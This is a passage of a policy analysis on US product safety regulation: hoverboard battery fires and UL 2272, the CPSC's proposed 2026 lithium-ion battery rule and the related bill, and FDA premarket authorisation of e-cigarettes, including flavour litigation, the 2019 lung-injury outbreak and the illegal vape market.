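At first sight, fires seem to have become less frequent after UL published the standard. Howell's letter reported 52 fires over the 79 days to February 17, 2016, or about 0.66 a day. Kaye later reported a total of 283 fire or overheating incidents up to February 2, 2018. Subtracting the first 52 leaves 231 over about 716 days, or 0.32 a day, roughly half the earlier rate.

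This comparison is unreliable. The earlier figure counts fires, while the later one also includes boards that overheated. Some incidents from the first winter could have been left out of the 52 because nothing burned or because the owner reported them late, and they would then appear among the 231. Both problems would make the later rate look too high. But it could also look too low, because reports of incidents in late 2017 may not have arrived by February 2018, and people may have been less likely to report a smoking hoverboard once the subject had left the news.

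The number of boards in use is a bigger gap in the evidence. Fires per board did not change if that number halved after the boom, but fell by about three quarters if it doubled. Bailey, Row and Kramer (2025), in *Safety Standard for Lithium-Ion Batteries Used in Micromobility Products and Electrical Systems*, a cost-benefit analysis by CPSC economists, put sales at about 1.15 million hoverboards in 2018. They got their 2015 figure of 1.07 million by projecting the later growth rate backwards, so it cannot capture the boom or its collapse. Even a reliable fall in fires per board would not show that the standard caused it, because retailers had withdrawn boards and the July 2016 recall covered 501,000 boards.

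Kaye also wrote that the 283 incidents "overwhelmingly" involved boards that did not comply with the standard. They led to 15 reported burns and seven cases of smoke inhalation, destroyed six homes and caused more than $9 million in property damage. One fire involving a non-compliant board, in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, in March 2017, killed two children. How strongly this supports UL 2272 depends on how many boards in people's homes were compliant at the time, and none from the 2015 boom were. If nine in ten boards in use were non-compliant, about nine in ten fires would have involved non-compliant boards even if the standard had done nothing.

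Bailey and colleagues reported that 89% of the electric scooters, hoverboards and similar products that CPSC staff checked in 2023 met the standard. If most fires still involved products that did not meet it, that would be much stronger evidence for the standard than it was before. However, staff chose the products they checked for convenience rather than at random, so the true share could be quite different.

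The economists assumed that complying with a slightly stricter version of the UL standards would prevent about 90% of the deaths and injuries that the proposed rule could address. That figure is an engineering judgement, not a measurement of how often certified boards catch fire. It may well be roughly right for fires that start with overcharging or a missing protection circuit, but it seems optimistic for fires that start with defective cells.

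### Deaths and injuries from 2017 to 2024

The best recent count, in the CPSC staff study *Micromobility Products-Related Deaths, Injuries, and Hazard Patterns* (Tark, 2026), is 17 hoverboard deaths in the United States from 2017 to 2024. Battery fires killed 11 people in five incidents, falls killed four, and motor vehicles struck and killed two riders. Eight of the 17 people killed were under 15.

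| Year | Reported deaths |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 4 |
| 2018 | 0 |
| 2019 | 0 |
| 2020 | 2 |
| 2021 | 8 |
| 2022 | 3 |
| 2023 | 0 |
| 2024 | 0 |

Deaths peaked in 2021, five years after UL published the standard. That doesn't prove boards were becoming more dangerous, since one house fire can kill several people and change a year's total. The zeros for 2023 and 2024 are provisional because death certificates can take up to two years to reach the agency. But at least five fatal fires in eight years show that the problem did not end with the boom.

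Tark also reported that CPSC staff had completed 197 detailed investigations of hoverboard incidents, 173 of which (88%) concerned fire. That percentage is not a reliable measure of fire's share of the harm, because the investigations came from complaints, news stories, death certificates and similar sources, which Tark describes as anecdotal. A burning hoverboard is more likely to make the news than a broken wrist.

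Tark estimated that American emergency departments treated about 163,300 hoverboard injuries over the eight years, 68% of them in children aged 5 to 14. Injuries were most frequent in December and January, presumably because so many boards are Christmas presents. Across hoverboards, electric scooters and electric bikes, the most common injuries were fractures, followed by bruises and scrapes, so most of the emergency visits were probably for falls and collisions.

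Annual visits fell from about 22,900 in 2017 to 10,600 in 2024. UL 2272 explains little of this decline, because it does not deal with riders' falls. Sales do not explain it either, if the economists are right that they rose slightly over the period. Children may be riding their boards less often or more skillfully.

### The Jetson Rogue

The Jetson Rogue hoverboards that were later recalled had a UL certification label on the underside, according to the CPSC's recall notice (2023). Jetson wrote on its recall page that the boards were labelled as certified to UL 2272, according to Bicycle Retailer's *CPSC announces recall of Jetson hoverboard model connected to fire* (2023). They were made in 2018 and 2019, after UL 2272 had become a consensus standard. Jetson Electric Bikes, of Brooklyn, New York, sold the Rogue for $100 to $150, through Target from August 2018 to June 2019 and on its own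 website until November 2021.

On April 1, 2022, a house fire in Hellertown, Pennsylvania, killed two sisters aged 10 and 15. Their father had bought a Rogue hoverboard at Target as a Christmas present for one of them. The local fire marshal determined that the fire started at the hoverboard, and the CPSC later reached the same conclusion, but the cause remains undetermined. The parents' lawsuit alleged that the board had short-circuited while charging.

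Jetson recalled about 53,000 boards on March 30, 2023, almost a year after the fire, and offered a full refund. By then there had been several other reports of Rogues burning, sparking or melting. The recall covered only the 42-volt version with a three-pin charging port, not boards with a one-pin port and a barcode. This suggests that the problem was specific to the recalled version, such as a fault in its design, parts or assembly.

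If the UL label was genuine, the board could still have had a defective cell, the factory could have changed a part after the laboratory approved the design, or the family could have used a different charger. The label could also have been false, though the CPSC did not describe it as counterfeit. A defective cell would show the limits of testing samples, while a changed part would be a failure of the factory inspections that are supposed to follow approval. Without a known cause, the case shows only that a UL label did not guarantee safety. The CPSC had already told buyers in 2018 that compliance with the standard did not guarantee it either.

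Target and Jetson agreed to pay $38.5 million to settle the lawsuit (Insurance Journal, 2024). The parents had claimed that both companies knew the board could catch fire without warning and sold it as safe anyway. Because the case settled, no court decided whether this was true. Unlike the Fox family, who could not identify the maker of their board, these parents could sue a known manufacturer and a large retailer.

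Other hoverboards have caused fires since. The CPSC's *DGL Group Recalls Hover-1 Helix Hoverboards Due to Fire Hazard* (2023) covers about 25,000 boards with batteries that could overheat. The company had received three reports of fire, and five people had symptoms such as headaches or coughing from the smoke, according to ConsumerAffairs' *DGL Group recalls Hover-1 Helix Hoverboards*. In March 2024, the CPSC (2024) told owners of the Evercross EV5, sold on the Amazon and Walmart websites, to stop using it immediately and remove its battery pack.

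## Why did a mandatory federal battery rule take more than ten years to propose?

UL published its first safety criteria for hoverboards in January 2016 and a full standard, UL 2272, that November. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) did not propose making the standard mandatory until June 2026, along with two related standards for electric bikes and their batteries. Much of the delay comes from the Consumer Product Safety Act, which requires the Commission to rely on a voluntary standard if it works well enough. Battery fires then became a problem in e-bikes and e-scooters too, and few e-bikes carried a safety mark, which strengthened the case for a rule. The Commission voted to propose one in April 2025, but eight days later President Trump removed three of its five members, and the proposal took another year to appear.

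### The legal preference for voluntary standards

Section 7 of the Act requires the Commission to rely on a voluntary standard when following that standard would adequately reduce the risk of injury and most products are likely to comply.

To write its own rule, the Commission must show that one of these conditions is not met. It must also find that the rule is reasonably necessary to reduce an unreasonable risk, that it serves the public interest, and that its expected benefits bear "a reasonable relationship" to its costs. Staff have to estimate how many products the rule would cover and how it would affect their price and availability.

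These conditions were hard to meet for hoverboards. Big retailers dropped uncertified boards after the CPSC's letter of February 2016. In a 2023 survey of shops, CPSC staff found a certification laboratory's mark on 17 of the 19 hoverboards, scooters and similar products they checked. With compliance that high, the Commission would have had to argue that UL 2272 itself was inadequate, and UL could respond by revising it. Fires continued after UL revised the standard in 2019, so on January 14, 2024, CPSC staff asked UL's technical committee for a working group. UL published a new edition that April. The revision probably made new boards safer, but it also gave the Commission a new text to assess before it could conclude that the voluntary standard had failed.

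Progress on e-bikes was slower. UL did not publish UL 2849, its standard for an e-bike's complete electrical system, until January 2020. In December 2021, CPSC staff attended a committee meeting to review numerous proposals for additional e-bike requirements. According to the CPSC's notice of proposed rulemaking, the committee had still not voted on them.

### Fires in e-bikes and e-scooters

Bailey and colleagues put US e-bike sales at about 272,000 in 2018, 898,000 in 2021 and 1.4 million in 2024. They identified 179 firms supplying the market, most of them importers of bikes made in China. Four large firms had the biggest individual shares, but small importers together sold more than half of the bikes. The hoverboard boom also involved many small sellers and imported batteries, but it developed over months, while the e-bike market grew over years.

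In the 2023 survey, only 10 of 93 e-bikes (11%) carried a certification mark. The survey was small and covered only physical shops, while about 80% of hoverboards and similar products are sold online, so the 89% figure for those products may be too high. The e-bike figure could be too low, since a bike can meet the standard without carrying a mark. But the gap is too wide for these problems to explain all of it.

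The CPSC counted 227 battery incidents from 2019 to 2023, which killed 39 people and injured 181. Most of the incidents came from one CPSC database, and staff judged how many of the incidents in that database the rule would have addressed.

| Product | Incidents in the database | Deaths | Incidents the rule would address |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-bikes | 67 | 12 | At least 84% |
| E-scooters | 65 | 13 | At least 88% |
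| Hoverboards, electric skateboards and others | 86 | 14 | At least 80% |

Hoverboards and similar devices still accounted for over a third of the deaths, so the hazard had mostly spread to new products rather than shifted away from old ones. By Bailey and colleagues' figures, nearly five times as many e-bikes as e-scooters were sold over those five years, yet the two products had almost the same number of deaths. Either e-scooters are much more dangerous or many e-bike fires are missing from the records.

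Eight fires caused 24 of the 39 deaths. Smoke inhalation is the most common cause of death in fires, and a battery burning in an apartment can kill people who never chose to buy it. In one apartment, batteries caught fire while charging with a separately bought charger plugged into an extension cord, killing a five-year-old girl and a 36-year-old woman. Homemade batteries caused four incidents and three deaths. After one fire, investigators found the remains of cardboard and duct tape and suspected that the owner had used a homemade battery with a kit that converts a bicycle into an e-bike.

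The true number of fires is almost certainly higher than the CPSC's count. *H R 973 One Pager*, an undated summary of a battery bill in Congress, cites 208 reported fires in 39 states between January 2021 and November 2022, nearly as many in 23 months as the CPSC counted in five years. The death rates are closer, at 19 deaths in those 23 months against the CPSC's 39 in five years, so the CPSC's count probably misses many more fires than deaths. According to the same summary, the CPSC had told manufacturers to meet the voluntary standards, but Chinese manufacturers were not doing so.

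Between January 2016 and November 2024, the CPSC also negotiated 29 recalls of hoverboards, e-bikes, scooters and similar products over fire and overheating, and issued nine public warnings. It preferred a rule partly because a recall covers one firm's product, and only after people have bought it.

### The vote of April 2025 and the withdrawal

CPSC staff sent the commissioners a draft rule in January 2025, and the Commission voted 3–2 on April 30 to propose it. Two days before the vote, the House of Representatives took up H.R. 973, a bill that would order the CPSC to issue a battery standard within 180 days of becoming law (*Setting Consumer Standards for Lithium-Ion Batteries Act*, Congressional Record, 2025).

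President Trump removed three commissioners on May 8. On May 13, the agency withdrew the proposal before it had appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

More than a year passed before the public could comment. In July 2026, Bicycle Retailer and Industry News attributed the delay partly to the break-up of the Commission and partly to a new procedure created by executive order. Other federal agencies reviewed the draft, and a White House office classed it as a "significant regulatory action". The CPSC approved publication on June 22, 2026, and the notice appeared two days later, with comments due by August 24. Feldman (2026) wrote in *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman* that the review had helped strengthen the proposal, and he stressed the problem of unsafe batteries imported from China.

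It is hard to tell how much the review improved the proposal. The economic analysis in the notice is still based on the January 2025 staff memo, although Bailey and colleagues had produced newer estimates that September.

### What the rule would require

The rule would make three UL standards mandatory, with changes: UL 2272 for hoverboards, e-scooters and similar devices, UL 2849 for e-bikes, and UL 2271 for replaceable batteries sold separately. It would also cover chargers sold separately and the electrical parts of conversion kits, which a test of the complete device does not include.

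The CPSC judged all three standards inadequate as written, mainly because of what owners do with their batteries. It proposed three additions:

- **Tamper resistance.** An owner must not be able to open the battery case with common household tools such as a screwdriver. UL 2272 already has such a requirement but accepts a seal that shows when someone has opened the case. The CPSC would remove that option, because a seal works only if the owner notices it and stops using the battery.
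- **Charging after deep discharge.** The laboratory drains the battery completely and immediately tries to charge it again, as a rider might after running it flat. The protection circuit has to refuse the charge while any cell is hotter than its maker's limit for charging. UL 2272 has a similar test, and the rule would extend it to e-bikes and separate batteries.
- **Reverse polarity.** The laboratory connects a power supply to the battery the wrong way round, at 125% of the maximum charging voltage, for four hours or until there is a fire or explosion. For a 42-volt battery, that means 52.5 volts. The reversed voltage must never reach the cells. None of the three standards has this test.

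Makers would also have to add warnings, such as one against homemade batteries. The rule would apply to products made more than 180 days after the final version is published. Until then, firms could not make or import non-compliant products at more than 120% of their recent monthly average, which would limit stockpiling.

The rule would not require independent certification for most products. An outside laboratory accepted by the CPSC would have to test children's products, but the maker of an adult e-bike could do its own testing and issue its own certificate. Products would have to pass UL's tests but would not need to carry the UL Mark. The CPSC would still gain power, because it could act against a product for breaking the rule without first having to argue, as it did with hoverboards in 2016, that a missing certificate pointed to a defect. Customs would also have to refuse shipments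 that lacked the maker's certificate.

### Costs and benefits

The CPSC's main estimate is that the rule would cost about $147 million a year and bring $61 million in benefits, or 42 cents for every dollar of cost. The costs come from better batteries and from sales lost when prices rise. Staff estimate that the rule would add $230 to the cost of an e-bike, about $115 to an e-scooter and about $163 to a hoverboard or similar device. The increase is roughly 7% of the average e-bike's price of about $3,150, but it would be a much larger share of the price of the cheapest models.

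The rule's benefits are mostly avoided deaths and injuries. Bailey and colleagues found 24 deaths from 2019 to 2023 that the rule could have addressed, about five a year. They later estimated the benefits at $73 million a year, which raises the return to 50 cents per dollar of cost.

The result depends heavily on how many people e-bike batteries kill. Fire records have no category for lithium-ion batteries, so an e-bike fire can go uncounted if nobody mentions the bike. The economists also calculated an upper bound by assuming that e-bikes are as deadly as e-scooters, which kill about 13 people a year per million non-compliant scooters in use. That assumption raises the benefits in the CPSC's notice to $473 million a year, or $3.23 per dollar of cost. According to Bailey and colleagues, the rule would break even if the e-bike death rate were only 15% of the e-scooter rate.

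There are good reasons to suspect an undercount, but the upper bound assumes that the two rates are equal and is not evidence that they are. The 42-cent figure also leaves out some losses, such as legal costs and damage to neighbours' homes when a fire spreads through an apartment building. The rule may well be worth its cost, but the available data do not establish that.

The Commission could have avoided much of this uncertainty by leaving e-bikes out. Staff thought the benefits would then very likely exceed the costs. But compliance is lowest for e-bikes, so that is where the voluntary system has most clearly failed. The economic case is stronger for hoverboards, but most of those in the shop survey already carried a mark, so the Commission has to rely mainly on its argument that UL 2272 is inadequate.

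The CPSC says a positive economic case "is not required" for it to improve safety by rule. That fits the Act's wording, which calls for a reasonable relationship between benefits and costs, not a net gain. Still, a firm challenging the rule in court would almost certainly start with the 42-cent figure.

### State laws and the industry's objections

Some state and local governments already required compliance with the UL standards. The CPSC expected these laws, along with insurers' demands, to raise compliance even without a federal rule. This expectation somewhat weakens the case for a federal rule, since the Commission has to show that makers would not comply on their own.

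A federal rule could also override these laws. Once a federal safety standard is in force, the Act bars states and cities from keeping different requirements for the same risk, except for products they buy for their own use. A law that requires UL 2849 as it stands, or certification by an independent laboratory, might count as different. A state or city could ask the Commission for an exemption, but it would have to show that its law gives significantly more protection and does not unduly burden trade between states. Under a federal rule, buyers in places with strict laws could lose the requirement for independent testing, although the rule would apply nationwide and include the three extra tests.

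The bicycle industry supports stronger standards but objects to parts of the proposal. Matt Moore, general counsel of the trade group PeopleForBikes, spoke at a CPSC hearing in October 2026, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *PeopleForBikes meets with CPSC about concerns over e-motos, battery standards* (2026). The group asked the agency to gather more supporting data and to adopt the UL standards unchanged. The request for data is reasonable, given the 2023 shop survey and the wide range of estimated benefits. Adopting the standards unchanged would be simpler for firms that already comply, but it would leave out the reverse-polarity test. It would also be legally awkward, because the Commission could no longer argue that UL 2272 was inadequate and would have to show that hoverboard makers were unlikely to follow it.

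Moore also warned against legitimizing conversion kits, which can push an ordinary bicycle beyond the speeds and loads its frame was built for. The rule's electrical tests do not address that danger. He asked for mandatory electrical standards for off-road "e-motos", electric motorcycles that can reach 60 miles an hour and that sellers sometimes market as e-bikes.

Some brands follow a European e-bike standard, EN 15194. The CPSC rejected it for its proposed rule because it covers only bikes whose motor assists a pedalling rider, has no equivalent flammability requirements, and does not test the whole electrical system with its intended battery. The last reason is the most important, because certified parts can still be dangerous when combined.

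### The rule and the bill in December 2026

The CPSC has not issued a final rule. The Act gives it 60 days after proposing a rule to issue or withdraw it, but the agency extended that period to allow for comments and the hearing. On October 16, Senators Kirsten Gillibrand and Chuck Schumer and Representative Ritchie Torres, all New York Democrats, wrote to the agency urging it to finish the rule (Fingerlakes1.com, *New York lawmakers press federal agency on e-bike battery safety rule*, 2026).

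Congress may force the decision. Torres introduced a battery bill in 2023, and the House passed it the following year, but it expired in the Senate. He reintroduced it in 2025 as H.R. 973, and the House approved it 365 to 42, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Federal lithium-ion battery safety standards bill one step closer to passage* (2026). The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on November 19, 2026, according to the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schumer Pass Lithium-Ion Battery Bill To Prevent Future Deadly Fires* (2026). Because the Senate made no amendments, the bill went straight to the President, according to Project Euthyna's *E-bike battery safety bill clears Congress, heading to the President's desk* (2026).

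The bill would change the procedure as well as the deadline. As introduced, U.S. Congress' *Setting Consumer Standards for Lithium-Ion Batteries Act* (2025) directs the CPSC to adopt the UL standards under section 553 of title 5, the ordinary process for federal rules. That process includes public notice and comment, but the Commission would not have to find that the voluntary standards have failed or that the benefits bear a reasonable relationship to the costs. Congress would in effect have made those judgements itself, as it did for toys and infant products in 2008.

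The President had not signed the bill by December 3. It is not among the laws in the White House's *Congressional Bills H.R. 2302, H.R. 2400, H.R. 5254, H.R. 7834* (2026), which covers December 2, or its *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026), which covers December 3. If the bill becomes law in December, the CPSC will have until about June 2027 to issue the standard.

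## What happened when e-cigarettes had to be approved before sale?

E-cigarettes heat a liquid, usually containing nicotine, into a mist that the user inhales. American law is much stricter on e-cigarettes than on hoverboards, because makers need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling them. But the FDA did not extend this rule to e-cigarettes until 2016, when shops across the country already stocked them, and makers of existing products did not have to apply until 2020. By May 2026 the agency had authorised only 45 e-cigarette products. Thousands of others were still on sale illegally, and in December 2025 they accounted for about 69% of e-cigarette spending in convenience stores, supermarkets and similar shops.

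An e-cigarette's battery can explode, its nicotine can addict teenagers, and an additive in its liquid can injure the lungs.

### Exploding batteries

E-cigarettes use lithium-ion cells, which can go into thermal runaway as they do in hoverboards, but people carry e-cigarettes in their pockets and hold them to their faces. The FDA began receiving voluntary reports of overheating, fires and explosions in 2011. The earliest national count, in the U.S. Fire Administration's *Electronic Cigarette Fires and Explosions* (2014), found 25 incidents in American news reports between 2009 and August 2014, with nine injuries and no deaths. At the time, more than 2.5 million Americans were using e-cigarettes, and the Fire Administration called such incidents rare.

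That count was almost certainly too low, because few minor burns make the news. *Electronic cigarette explosion and burn injuries, US Emergency Departments 2015-2017* used hospital emergency department data instead and concluded that there were more injuries than earlier reports had estimated.

The CPSC could not respond as it did to hoverboards, because e-cigarettes count as tobacco products, which the FDA regulates. UL wrote a voluntary standard, UL 8139, for the electrical systems of vaping devices, including the battery and the charging and heating circuits. This kind of certification is best suited to explosions, because laboratories can test for them, as they do with hoverboards. But UL 8139 does not cover the liquid's effects on the body, so a device could pass and still addict or poison its user.

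### Nicotine and teenagers

An e-cigarette that works as its maker intended can still addict a teenager, and no electrical test can detect that. *Sales of Unauthorized E-Cigarettes in the United States, December 2025* (Schoute, Kittle and colleagues, 2026) reports that 7.8% of American high-school students and 3.5% of middle-school students were using e-cigarettes in 2024. Both rates were well below their 2019 peak, but about 1.6 million minors still vape, according to HealthDay's *Crackdown on Vapes Falling Short, Report Finds* (2026).

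Flavours are at the centre of the dispute. Among current users, 97.7% of those aged 13 to 17 and 95.5% of those aged 18 to 27 reported using a flavoured product, according to *The majority of e-cigarettes on the market are illegal*, a page by the anti-smoking organisation Truth Initiative. A taste for flavours therefore does not distinguish teenagers from young adults. Adults who are trying to give up cigarettes may want flavours too, so a regulator that bans fruit flavours to protect teenagers may also remove something that helps smokers quit.

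### The lung injury outbreak of 2019

In the summer of 2019, American hospitals began to see patients with severe lung injuries after vaping. Doctors called the condition EVALI ("e-cigarette, or vaping, product use-associated lung injury"). New cases peaked in mid-September and then fell steadily. By February 18, 2020, every state had reported cases, and there had been 2,807 hospital cases or deaths in total. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC, 2020) had confirmed 68 deaths.

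Investigators traced most cases to products containing THC, the main psychoactive substance in cannabis, particularly those that people got informally, for example from dealers. Of the hospital patients, 82% reported using THC products. Nicotine e-cigarettes had been an obvious possible cause because millions of people used them.

The FDA and state laboratories tested samples of the products and found vitamin E acetate, an oily form of the vitamin that dealers apparently used to thicken diluted THC oil. This was not enough to establish the cause, because healthy users might have been inhaling the same additive. Stronger evidence came from CDC laboratories, which found vitamin E acetate in lung fluid from patients in several parts of the country but not in fluid from people without EVALI. In *Outbreak of Lung Injury*, the CDC called the additive "strongly linked" to the outbreak, though it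 could not rule out other chemicals in some cases. Nearly a fifth of the patients had not reported using THC. Some may have been unwilling to admit it, but others may have become ill from a different cause.

The outbreak therefore came mainly from products that the nicotine rules did not cover. The FDA's approval system covers tobacco products, and a cartridge that contains only THC is not one. A dealer selling an illegal drug would not have applied for approval anyway, and in 2019 even the makers of nicotine products did not yet have to apply. EVALI is weak evidence for or against requiring approval for nicotine e-cigarettes. It is more like the hoverboard fires, because many sellers seem to have used the same dangerous component, which buyers could not see.

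### The deeming rule

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 gave the FDA power over tobacco. Before a company can sell a new tobacco product, the FDA must weigh its effects on the whole population and find that it is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". An e-cigarette might qualify because it helps smokers give up cigarettes, or fail because it would attract young people who would never have smoked. Most older cigarettes are exempt because they are not "new" under the Act.

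The Act did not automatically cover e-cigarettes, but in 2016 the FDA's "deeming" rule classed them and other products as tobacco products under it. Almost every e-cigarette on sale was now a new product without authorisation. Enforcing the law at once would have taken nearly all of them off the market, so the FDA let makers keep selling while they prepared applications, and in 2017 it extended this grace period. In 2019 a federal court ruled the extension unlawful and set a deadline for applications, which was postponed during the pandemic to September 2020.

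The FDA received just over 1,000 applications in 2018 and 2019. In 2020 and 2021 it received more than 25 million, according to *Tobacco Products*, a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office. The total is so large partly because the FDA counts applications by product. A change of flavour, nicotine strength or volume makes a different product, so a small company that mixes its own liquids can have hundreds of products.

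FDA staff first check whether an application is complete enough to accept. They then carry out a preliminary scientific review and refuse to file any application that lacks necessary information, according to FDA's *Tobacco Product Applications*. Only applications that pass both checks get a full scientific review. The agency is handling so many applications that FDA's *PMTA Metrics for Acceptance, Filing and Review/Action Phases* describes its counts as accurate only to within about 10%.

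The law gives the FDA 180 days to decide on an application. From 2018 to 2025 it took 507 days on average, and at the end of 2025 it had not finished reviewing almost 132,000 applications from the surge. GAO noted that poor-quality applications had slowed the work. It also found that the FDA's data system did not track the steps of the scientific review, so the agency could not tell whether it was meeting its targets for that review.

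The FDA authorised its first e-cigarette in October 2021. By May 2026 it had authorised 45, including products from Juul, NJOY, Vuse and Glas. Nearly all the other applications it has finished reviewing ended without authorisation, many because the paperwork was incomplete.

### Flavours and the courts

The FDA refused many flavoured products because their makers had not shown that the flavours helped adult smokers more than tobacco-flavoured e-cigarettes did. The maker of a mango liquid, for example, had to show that mango led more smokers to quit, by enough to outweigh its appeal to teenagers. Lawyers call this the comparative-efficacy standard.

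Wages and White Lion Investments, which traded as Triton Distribution, challenged the FDA's refusal in court, arguing that the agency had told applicants one thing and then required another. In January 2024 the full Fifth Circuit appeals court agreed by ten votes to six in *Wages and White Lion Investments v. FDA*, with the opinion written by Oldham (2024). *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, a summary by the law firm Carlton Fields, reports that one of the court's objections was that the FDA had called marketing plans "critical" and then, to save time, had not read Triton's.

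The Supreme Court overturned that judgment in 2025. It rejected the argument that the FDA had unlawfully changed its position by asking for comparative evidence, according to the law firm Keller and Heckman's *Fifth Circuit Vacates FDA PMTA Denials*. The Court did not decide whether the FDA could apply the same standard to every flavoured product without first publishing it for comment.

On August 19, 2026, three Fifth Circuit judges cancelled the FDA's refusals of e-cigarette applications in seven combined cases (Fifth Circuit, 2026). According to Spencer Fane's *Fifth Circuit Determines FDA's E-Cigarette Review Standard Violated Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, the judges regarded the repeated refusals as a rule that the agency must "rethink" or adopt properly, through notice and comment. The FDA can still ask for comparative evidence, so makers have won a new review but not a right to sell.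 Lawyers had made a similar complaint about the CPSC's 2016 hoverboard letter.

By then the FDA had found another way to approve flavours. On May 5, 2026, the FDA (2026) authorised four pods made by Glas, including the first the agency had authorised in a flavour other than tobacco or menthol. To unlock the device, users have to prove their age with a government ID and pair the device with a phone. The device stops working if it is separated from the phone, and the app runs random biometric checks. In the company's tests, most adults aged 21 and over could unlock it, while younger people could not.

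A memo released in June showed how much the FDA's decision depended on the lock. Smokers who tried Glas vapes were much more likely to switch completely from cigarettes during a three-month study, but *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (Perrone, 2026) reported no statistically significant difference between the mango and blueberry flavours and a tobacco-flavoured e-cigarette. The FDA decided that the company did not need to show that the flavours had an extra benefit for adults, because young people were unlikely to use them. That is reasonable if the lock works as well in homes as it did in tests. The American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network had already condemned the decision in *FDA's Authorization of New Flavored E-Cigarette Products Threatens Progress* (2026). In August the FDA authorised a new Juul device with age verification, though only with tobacco and menthol cartridges (CBS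 News, *Juul can sell updated e-cigarette with age-verification system, FDA says*, 2026).

### The market in December 2025

Schoute and colleagues matched the FDA's list of authorised products against scanner data from American shops for the four weeks to December 28, 2025. They classed 69.4% of sales by value as unauthorised. The share varied greatly by flavour.

| Flavour | Share of all e-cigarette sales | Share of that flavour's sales with FDA authorisation |
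|---|---|---|
| All other flavours (fruit, sweet, mint and so on) | 38.8% | 0% |
| Menthol | 38.6% | 26.1% |
| Tobacco | 20.8% | 93.1% |
| Unknown or not applicable | 1.9% | 61.5% |

The illegal market includes many refill pods for reusable devices as well as cheap fruit-flavoured disposables. Unauthorised products made up 97.6% of disposable e-cigarette sales and half of refill pod sales. The unauthorised pods accounted for about two fifths of the unauthorised market by value. Many of them were probably menthol, since unauthorised menthol products and unauthorised pods each accounted for about 28% of all sales. Some may come from established companies that are challenging the FDA's refusals in court.

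The 69.4% figure could be too high or too low. Makers may change a product's label after approval without telling the public, so the researchers may have missed some legal sales. But their data also leave out vape shops and websites, where illegal products are probably more common. Other estimates differ because they measure different things. Truth Initiative's *U.S. retail sales data show 86% of e-cigarette sales are for illegal products* gives a higher figure for 2024, when the FDA had authorised only 34 products. The agency has since authorised Juul's pods, which made an existing brand's sales legal without changing what people bought. Reuters counted only unauthorised flavoured disposables and put them at 35% of tracked sales in 2024.

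Disposable e-cigarettes rose from 25.9% of units sold in February 2020 to 57.7% in March 2026, according to the North American Quitline Consortium. The FDA's 2020 enforcement policy probably contributed, because it prioritised flavoured cartridges over disposables.

### Enforcement

The FDA can refuse permission to sell an e-cigarette, but taking products off the market requires inspectors, customs officers and courts. More than 6,000 e-cigarette products were on sale in the United States in June 2024, according to GAO's *Combating Illicit Substances* (2026). From fiscal year 2022 to 2025, the Justice Department took 88 enforcement actions, 50 of which only added online sellers to a list of businesses breaking the rules. Department officials told GAO that e-cigarette work was small compared with their other responsibilities.

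The largest operations were seizures. In October 2024 a federal task force helped seize 3 million e-cigarettes from China, worth an estimated $76 million at retail. Tracked shops sold 12.5 million disposables in December 2024, according to Truth Initiative, so the seizure equaled about a week of those sales. In September 2025 the task force seized more than 2 million vaping products from distributors and shops in seven states.

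These efforts may have had some effect. Reuters reported that sales of unauthorised flavoured disposables fell from $3.2 billion in 2023 to $2.4 billion in 2024, as import controls hurt some brands. Monthly sales of all disposables had fallen to 10.6 million units by March 2026. But some customers may have moved to vape shops and websites, which the figures do not cover.

Shopkeepers also have trouble telling which products are legal. Schoute and colleagues blamed a lack of public data, which makes it harder for retailers to comply. Amazon and Target dropped hoverboards as a whole category, but a convenience store that sells e-cigarettes has to tell a few dozen legal ones from thousands of illegal ones, and the labels may not match the FDA's list.

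In June 2026 the FDA (2026) proposed a rule that would make it easier to identify illegal products from foreign makers.

### The policy change of May 2026

On May 8, 2026, the FDA (2026) announced that it would generally not prioritise enforcement against some unauthorised e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches whose applications were still under review. To qualify, an application for a new product must have passed the preliminary scientific review. For flavours other than tobacco, it must also contain enough data to judge the product's effect on public health. The policy does not cover products that look like toys, phones or game consoles or that show cartoon characters. The FDA will also consider high nicotine content, a lack of child-resistant packaging and fire risk, and it plans to publish a list of the products covered by the policy.

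Products under FDA review remain illegal, and the agency's new enforcement policy gives them no safe harbour, according to National Law Review's *FDA’s New ENDS and Nicotine Pouch Enforcement Guidance* (2026). But Regulatory Oversight's *New FDA Guidance Clarifies Enforcement Discretion Policy* (2026) predicts that the policy will let many of them stay on sale during review. This resembles the grace period that a court struck down in 2019, except that companies must first file a serious application.

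Some FDA enforcement officials learned of the policy only the night before, according to AP's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026). The agency published it as final, without the usual public comment period. Mitch Zeller, the FDA's former tobacco director, wondered whether the agency's experts had opposed the policy and "were ordered to do it anyway".

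In July, paediatricians, health groups and parents sued the FDA in Maryland, arguing that the policy let products bypass the review that Congress required and would harm young people, according to Law360's *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance*. In October the maker of Naked 100, a brand of flavoured liquid, asked the court to let it help defend the policy, saying that a reversal could push its products off shelves, Law360's *Vape Co. Eyes Intervention In FDA E-Cigarette Suit* reported.

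On September 28, 2026, the FDA (2026) announced that it would consider replacing its 2021 rule on applications, citing the growth of the illegal market as one reason. It will keep reviewing applications in the meantime, and any new rule must still apply the Act's public health test.

### Arguments over the approval system

Supporters of strict approval blame weak enforcement for the illegal market. Truth Initiative's *FDA Must Maintain Strong Scientific Review Process for New Tobacco Products* (2026) urges the FDA to keep its scientific review and crack down on illegal sales. The approval requirement gives the FDA grounds to seize a product without proving it has hurt anyone, a power the CPSC lacked in the hoverboard boom. It also led makers to pay for research on whether their products help smokers quit. But it has not kept fruit and sweet flavours off the shelves. Teenage vaping has fallen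 since 2019, but it is hard to credit the approval system because Congress raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 at the end of that year and the pandemic then closed schools.

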